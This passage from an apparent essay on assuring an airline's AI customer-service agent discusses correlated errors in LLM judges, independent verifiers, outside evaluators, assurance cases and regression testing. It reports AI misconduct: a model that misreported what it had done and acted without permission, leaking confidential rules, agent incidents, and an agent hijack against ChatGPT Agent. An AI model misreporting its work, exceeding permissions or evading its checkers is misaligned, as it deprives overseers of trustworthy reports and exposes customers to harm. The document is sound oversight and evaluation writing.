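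| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the check still fails if the builder and its checker choose the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

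Agreement alone can be misleading because two good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. In its simplest form, the measure they build on is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their mistakes were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

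In one study, nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this was justified, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

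The models in these studies are now old. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared flaw than they seem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Models as judges and reviewers

Shared mistakes matter less if models rarely make them. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 2,458 yes-or-no checks on research reports and recorded runs of coding agents, and compared their answers with carefully reviewed human labels. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on criteria the agent had met and its accuracy on criteria the agent hadn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4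 scored highest on the coding runs, at 89.4%. The human reference scores were 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding runs, so the best models were about as reliable as a trained person.

The comparison favours the models somewhat because the researchers had removed ambiguous criteria. In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a secret key. The agent correctly refuses but mentions a rule it was supposed to keep confidential. The judge overlooks this, apparently because the refusal was right. A judge at the airline could similarly approve a correct refusal that includes an unauthorised promise of a voucher.

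Asking a model which rules it can check reliably doesn't solve the problem. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models overestimate what a model can verify and tend to be wrong about the same criteria. Part of the evidence comes from 36 invented records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The airline can instead test its judge on examples with known answers.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Reviewing one is harder than answering yes-or-no questions because the reviewer has to notice what the argument leaves out. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that LLMs can help write or criticise such arguments. They found 14 works, only eight of which included a study of how well the models did.

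None of the eight studies convinced Graydon and Lehman. Some quizzed models on notation, which the models could have learned from online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce objections that people had already raised. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the known objections to an argument about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, but that argument may have been in its training data. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases. They add that supervising a model's review is a different task from reviewing, and nobody knows how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the tools remain "experimental".

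In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The reviews were useful, but some were too generic or contained invented problems, so people still had to correct them. Newer models may do much better, but their reviews are still difficult to judge.

DO-178C allows a tool to replace the second person in a review, so a model could in principle fill that role. The developer would then have to qualify the model as a tool or have someone check its output.

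### A fresh context or a different model

Coding agents often write a program, write its tests and then report that everything passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes giving the tests to a separate verifier that doesn't see the builder's conversation. The builder can't start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier gets no reward for approving the program. If it finds a fault, it sends the builder an example of the failure but not the test or a correction.

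Before anyone writes the program, a person approves a Verification Contract. It lists what the program must guarantee, what evidence would show this, and which questions the specification leaves open. For the airline's lookup tool, an entry might look like this:

- **Guarantee:** No lookup returns a booking unless the customer has entered the code for that booking.
- **Evidence:** The tests cover missing, expired and wrong codes, and detect every fault that testers deliberately put into the check.
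- **Open question:** May a travel agent look up a client's booking?

The contract is still only a proposal, because Sion and April's experiment gave the verifiers the specification directly. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before running the experiment on three small services, for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Models from two other companies wrote the bookings and loans services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times, and all 15 programs were correct, so the researchers measured how well each set of tests detected 46 faults they had planted.

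| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked after fixing the test harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 | 0 |
| The same model in a fresh context | 95.4% | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh context | 85.1% | 4 | 0 |

The fresh-context verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on 34, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006). In one planted fault, the service recognised a repeated payment only within the same login session, so a customer who logged in again could pay twice. The builder's own code handled this case correctly, but the builder never tested it.

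Some of the fresh-context verifier's advantage may come from extra work. It typically used about 126,000 additional tokens per service. It also saw faulty versions of the program that its tests had missed, and could add tests to detect them. On the loans service, the verifier found no more faults than the builder's tests, which already found 14 of 15 in every run.

The verifier from another provider did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. But the study compared only one pair of models, so we can't tell whether the gap came from the change of provider or from a difference in capability. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens.

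The verifiers' tests also blocked many correct programs, mostly because the researchers' harness ran some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. The builder noticed this in one case and rightly refused to change its code. After the researchers fixed the harness, the same-model verifier still blocked eight correct programs. Six of these blocks disappeared when the researchers left out tests that the reference program also failed. The other two came from a test of behaviour that the specification left open. Since no final program was faulty, the study couldn't show how often the verifier would have stopped a bad one.

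Other evidence is more favourable to using different models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so capability may again explain the result. A fresh context alone made no significant difference. Song also excluded one set of reviews because its origin was doubtful, and the remaining same-model reviews lack raw output. On exam-style problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing answers by agreement among different models worked better than having one model judge its own, on all seven benchmarks.

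A different model can therefore help, but a weaker one may not, and buying from another provider doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

Sion and April studied software that agents write, not how agents behave in service, so applying their result to the airline's agent is an inference. It seems reasonable that someone who writes test conversations from the refund policy, without seeing the prompt, will think of cases that the prompt's author missed, but Sion and April did not test this.

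### Outside evaluators and the law

Some organisations outside the AI companies test models before release, including the American nonprofit METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They mostly look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards.

Independent evaluators' access depends largely on their agreements with AI companies. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave METR a few weeks with the model, access to its reasoning, and answers to questions about its training. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report came closer to what an independent reviewer needs, because METR saw unpublished figures and made its doubts public.

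| Evaluator | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Own staff and tests, but the company decides what they can see | Own management, but the company controls timing and sometimes publication | Donations, with no payment from the companies for evaluations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Own staff and tests, with access by agreement | Part of a UK government department | Public money |
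| CAISI | Own staff and tests, with access by agreement | Part of the US Department of Commerce, which also promotes American industry | Public money |

Of the three kinds of independence, financial independence is the strongest here, although METR has accepted free model access and computing credits. Managerial independence is the weakest, because a company can usually decide whether an evaluation happens and how long it lasts, whereas a large NASA project can't simply decline independent verification and validation.

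Outsiders can still find problems that developers miss. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The law requires less independence than this. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets the providers do it themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also commit to outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find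 a qualified evaluator. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

None of these rules requires the airline to get an independent check of its customer service agent. An outside evaluation of the model also wouldn't show whether the agent follows the airline's refund policy.

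### Who should check the airline's agent

The airline's internal audit department is a sensible choice for most of the work because it doesn't report to the head of customer service, who wants shorter queues. It should choose the test conversations itself, and the airline should set its budget before anyone knows the results. The auditors write tests from the policy before they see the prompt, and ask the policy's owner about any rule they can't interpret. An engineer who didn't write the gates reviews the gates' code and the specifications for their proofs.

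Someone outside the airline should also check the lookup tool. A wrong refund costs the airline money, so it has its own reason to prevent one. A leaked itinerary mainly harms the passenger, so the airline may be tempted to downplay the risk. The airline could hire a security firm to attack the lookup gate for two weeks, agree in advance that the firm decides what to try, and have it report directly to the board.

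The auditors can use a model to judge replies, but they have to measure what it misses. False promises are rare, so people would have to read thousands of unflagged replies to find a few. It takes less work to write 100 false promises into copies of real replies and count how many the judge catches. The planted promises should imitate real mistakes, or they may be too easy to catch.

Suppose the airline's judge misses 20 of 100 false promises in a test, and a second judge from another vendor also misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same promise in only about four cases. In the airline's test, both miss the same 12, so together they catch 88% instead of 96%. To show that false promises occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, with the same allowance of two detected, the airline needs about 7,200 conversations with both judges, compared with 7,900 with one.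 If it had assumed independence, it would have planned only about 6,600, which is too few.

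## Combining the evidence for a release decision and repeating it after changes

The airline now has a gate proof, test results, coverage figures and the auditors' findings, and someone has to use them to decide whether the agent may deal with customers.

### Deciding by completed objectives

Under DO-178C, the decision is based on a list of objectives for the software's level. The developer supplies evidence for each objective, and the authority's specialists examine samples of it, typically in four reviews between the first plans and final approval. At the end, the developer submits a Software Accomplishment Summary of how it met the objectives and which known problems remain. Nobody calculates an overall score, so a Level A developer who has met 70 of the 71 objectives still has to meet the last one or persuade the authority to accept an equivalent.

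This makes decisions fairly predictable, but DO-178C contains little explanation of why these objectives together are enough. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project for the FAA. For Level D, the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function with acceptable safety. The two premises are that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies them. A separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence, such as adequate planning, configuration management and quality assurance.

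An argument also needs a warrant, the reason its premises are enough to support its conclusion. Holloway and Graydon added as little reasoning of their own as possible, and in many places they found no warrant in DO-178C or its companion guide. For example, the developer has to show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, and are accurate and consistent. The only warrant Holloway and Graydon could write for this step was that showing these things is sufficient for Level D. They also had to assume that everyone agrees on what "accurate" means, because DO-178C doesn't define it.

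The missing warrants cause little trouble while developers build the kind of software the committee had in mind. They matter when a developer wants to replace one kind of evidence with another, because someone must then work out what the original evidence was for. Holloway and Graydon describe an earlier project in which researchers at the University of York and the company QinetiQ did this for testing. The researchers developed arguments that a replacement such as formal proof could be at least as convincing as testing, and the group that wrote DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, considered their results.

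### Writing the argument down

In an assurance case, the developer states the argument openly, including the claims, the evidence for each, the reasons why that evidence is enough, and the assumptions. This leaves room for new kinds of evidence. No DO-178C objective calls for a random sample of 7,900 conversations, but in an assurance case the sample can support a claim about false promises. The airline's case might have four main claims:

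| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations | Gate proof, sample of conversations, audit of booking records | Almost all booking records are correct |
| False promises occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | Sample of conversations, measured accuracy of the judge | Customers write much as they did last year |
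| Fewer than 1 in 100 seat changes are wrong | Script that compares changes with requests | The test requests resemble real ones |
| Only someone with the code for a booking can see it | Tests of the lookup gate, attack by an outside firm | The code reaches only the customer |

The main objection to assurance cases is that people can write them to suit a conclusion. A team that wants to release its product will look for evidence in favour and choose claims which that evidence supports. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, but that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

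Defenders of safety cases reply that a team can also complete a list of objectives without much thought, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. Holloway and Graydon drop the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from a common definition of a safety case because a case may be none of these. There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases or fixed objectives lead to safer systems.

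The reply is only convincing if somebody attacks the argument. Before it sees any results, the airline should therefore write down its claims, its limits and the results that would block a release. It should then have the internal auditors argue against release. For the harness, which is ordinary code, a fixed list of objectives works well and leaves less room for motivated reasoning.

### Multiplying two failure rates

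The first claim in the table combines evidence about the model with evidence about the gate. A refund is improper if the customer isn't owed it. For each conversation,

P(improper refund) = P(model proposes one) × P(gate passes it, given that proposal).

Suppose the airline can show that the model proposes an improper refund in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations, and that the gate passes at most 1 in 100 of those proposals. The airline then pays an improper refund in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is about one every ten days, or roughly 11,000 dollars a year at 310 dollars each.

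The second figure must be measured on improper proposals alone. Suppose testers send the gate 1,000 refund requests, ten of them improper, and it decides five wrongly. If all five errors were improper refunds that the gate let through, it passed half of the improper proposals, even though its overall error rate of 0.5% appears to meet the limit easily. The airline would then pay up to five improper refunds a day.

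To show with 95% confidence that the gate passes fewer than 1 in 100 improper proposals, testers need it to block all of 299 such proposals. Ordinary conversations produce them too slowly, so testers have to provoke them. In the trace table, the five conversations in which no refund was due produced 13 improper proposals in 100 runs. At that rate, about 2,300 runs would produce the 299, preferably with many different conversations.

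These proposals also have to fail in the ways real ones do. Because of the gate proof, an improper refund can get through only if one of the proof's assumptions is false. The most awkward case is a wrong booking record, because both the model and the gate rely on it. Testers who use a simulated booking system with perfect records will never see this failure.

If one refund in 1,000 rests on a wrong record, as in the earlier example, an airline issuing 300 refunds a day makes an improper payment about every three days, even if the gate blocks every other improper proposal. For that to fall to one every ten days, fewer than 1 in 3,000 refunds can rest on a wrong record. The airline can check this before release with a script that compares last year's refunds with flight records. Finding no wrong records in a random sample of about 9,000 refunds would be enough.

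If the airline fixes a limit for each of the two figures in advance and requires the agent to meet both, it can test each at 95% confidence without adjustment. An agent that exceeds the combined limit must exceed at least one of the separate limits, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that limit. But if analysts run the tests first and then multiply the resulting upper bounds, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 10%.

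Calculating each bound with 97.5% confidence brings the total back to 5%. The number of conversations needed then rises from 2,995 to 3,688 if none contains an improper proposal, and the number of improper proposals needed rises from 299 to 368. The airline's main sample of 7,900 conversations is already large enough for the first bound if it contains at most two improper proposals.

### Layers that all have to hold

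The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a more general way to combine evidence. Each layer of protection has a contract under which it guarantees a property with some probability if a stated assumption is true. That property is the next layer's assumption.

Their example is a care robot that a caregiver sends to three residents' rooms. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and rules, such as not disturbing people at rest times. The second checks whether current conditions are ones for which somebody has certified the robot, and may forbid a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third limits speed and force as the robot moves. The overall probability of safety is

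P(safe) = P(first holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given the first two).

If each layer holds 99% of the time, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time, however the failures are related.

This formula resembles the airline's, but the robot is unsafe if any layer fails, while the airline loses money only if the model and the gate both fail. Suppose two parts each fail 10% of the time. If either failure causes harm, harm occurs in 19% of runs when the failures are independent and 10% when they always coincide. If harm requires both failures, the figures are 1% and 10%. Assuming independence when failures share causes therefore makes the robot look less safe than it is and the airline's gate look much better than it is.

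Bensalem and colleagues list three open problems. The first is estimating the probabilities. Standard statistical methods assume independent observations, but each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps. Uncertainty also grows with each added layer, and layers that use the same model can fail together. The second is drift, where the situation moves away from the one the contract assumed. A traditional contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is even slightly false. The researchers would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the drift, but nobody has a good way to measure drift for agents that work with language. The third is systems with several agents, where one agent can mislead another without sending any openly malicious instruction.

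They also argue that safe agents need at least three layers, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. This argument is more persuasive for robots than for the airline, where the gate checks the policy and the current booking record in one step.

### Changing one thing at a time

Any such argument applies to one version of the system. In certified software, configuration control tracks that version. The team gives every requirement, source file, tool, test and result an identifier and a version number, then freezes the approved set as a baseline. Nobody may change a baseline item without a recorded reason and an approval. The team also archives everything needed to build the same program again years later.

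Engineers do an impact analysis before a change. They follow the trace links from the item they plan to change to everything that depends on it, then decide which reviews and tests to repeat. A small change to well-separated code may need only a few.

Suppose the airline lowers its refund limit from 500 dollars to 400. In the gate, a programmer changes one number, and the trace links lead to rule R3, tests T9 and T10, and one condition in the proof. However, the prompt also contains the limit, because it instructs the model to hand larger refunds to a person. Changing the prompt could affect how the agent answers any customer, and no trace links show which answers are unaffected. The airline can avoid this by having the harness make the handover whenever the gate rejects an amount, so the prompt no longer needs to mention the limit. Moving rules from the prompt into code therefore also reduces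 the work of later changes.

The model is harder to control because the vendor runs it. Vendors often offer both dated versions of a model and a general name that points to the newest version. An airline that uses the general name may get a different model overnight. A dated version is much better, but the vendor may change the chips or software that serve it, and will eventually withdraw it. The airline should ask for a contract term that requires notice of such changes, and record the model version, settings and prompt version with each run.

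Even an improved model can invalidate old results, because a vendor that retrains the model to correct its arithmetic may also change how firmly it refuses vouchers. Anyone doing an impact analysis for a new model has to assume that any behaviour may have changed.

### Testing whether a change made the agent worse

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) describes a tool for repeating tests after such changes. The tool calculates a confidence interval for the agent's success rate over several runs, instead of passing or failing a test on one run. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. If the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the tester needs more runs. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end just reaches 85%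 and the agent passes.

The tool can use a sequential test to reduce the number of runs. After each run, it updates a score that compares how well two explanations fit the results so far, for example that the success rate is still 90% or that it has fallen to 80%. It stops once the score shows that one fits much better than the other.

The tool also measures coverage in five ways: the share of tools used, sequences of actions seen, internal states reached, extreme input values tried, and intended models tested. Nobody knows how many sequences are possible, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen:

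estimated total = sequences seen + (number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice).

If the airline's tests produce 40 different sequences, of which 12 occur once and six occur twice, the estimated total is 52 and the coverage is 77%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

Bhardwaj tested five models in three kinds of work, with 7,605 runs that cost 227 dollars in total. When compared with a fixed 100 runs, the sequential test needed only 22, or 78% fewer. But every run in this comparison succeeded, so the test could always stop as early as possible. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the paper's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for the example above, which saves roughly half the runs.

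Another method reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of numbers describing, for example, which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what the run cost. It then compares the fingerprints of two versions of the agent. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass rates detected none. However, the success rate had not fallen, so pass rates had no drop to detect, and a change in behaviour may be harmless. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents are still to come, so it isn't clear how well the method separates real deterioration from false alarms.

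The largest saving, 100%, comes from reusing recordings of earlier runs. Recordings are useful for measuring coverage or checking old runs against a new rule. But as Bhardwaj acknowledges, a new version of the agent has no recordings yet, so testing it for deterioration requires new runs.

A short sequential test each morning is an easy way for the airline to notice that the vendor has changed the model. It can't replace the main sample, because 22 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 13%, and the airline's limit for false promises is 1 in 1,000.

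### What to repeat after a model swap

Bensalem and colleagues point out that when a developer replaces the model, the structure of the contracts still holds but the probabilities must be measured again. Similarly, some of the airline's evidence would still apply after a model change, and the rest would need to be collected again.

| Evidence | After a model swap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the refund gate | Keep | It doesn't depend on what the model writes |
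| Harness tests with fixed replies, and their coverage and mutation score | Keep, and add replies if the output format changes | They test code that hasn't changed |
| Policy rules and test conversations | Keep | They come from the airline's policy |
| Results of the conversations and rewordings | Redo | They describe the old model |
| Rate of improper refund proposals | Redo | It depends on the model |
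| Share of improper proposals that the gate passes | Check again | The new model may make different kinds of mistakes |
| Share of false promises that the judge catches | Measure again | The new model may word them differently |

The judge is a model too, so replacing it also means measuring its accuracy again, even if the agent stays the same.

Repeating the work is affordable. If a test conversation costs ten cents, the main sample of 7,900 costs 790 dollars. If the judge flags 2% of the conversations, people have to read 158 of them. The airline could do this for each new vendor model it wants to use. It should keep the old version available until the new one has passed, so that a failed test doesn't leave it without an agent.

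### A release that failed its tests

A release test is useful only if a bad result can stop the release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the release because the model was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more often went ahead without asking permission. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, so a test of capability alone would have favoured the release. Comparing it with the previous version revealed the problem, which is a good argument for running the same safety tests on every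 version.

OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so cancelling the release is better evidence that its tests matter than a series of passes would be. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. One cancellation also doesn't show how often an unsafe model would pass.

An airline that used the vendor's general model name would have depended entirely on that decision. If it had used a dated version and run its own tests, it would have had a second chance to catch a model that reports refunds it hasn't sent.

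### Reporting problems after release

Some faults will appear only in service. For certified software, a problem report records what went wrong, which version it affected and what the team did about it. A developer may leave some problems open at approval, but has to list them and explain their effect on safety. After approval, American manufacturers normally have to report certain serious failures to the FAA within 24 hours of confirming that they occurred. The FAA can then order a correction on every affected aircraft, and a separate agency investigates accidents.

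AI companies have begun to publish incident reports, but with fewer fixed rules. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites.

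Other developers can use these reports to add similar situations to their tests. Some have also led to action. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an earlier incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Aviation engineers similarly correct the process as well as the single fault.

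The differences from aviation are mainly in timing and control. Many of the incidents became public months after they happened, and the companies largely decided what to investigate and how much to disclose. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but it defines such incidents narrowly. No authority can order every company that uses a faulty model to correct its agent, the way the FAA can order operators to fix a faulty aircraft.

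The airline can adopt the aviation practice for its own agent without waiting for a law. Each problem report should include the model, prompt and harness versions, the trajectory, and the claim in the assurance case that the problem calls into question. Staff can then compare the reports with the limits in the case. If improper refunds occur in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations, the airline should expect no more than about three in 30 days. The chance of eight or more would be only about 1%, so if the auditors find that many, the airline should have staff handle all refund requests until it knows which assumption failed.
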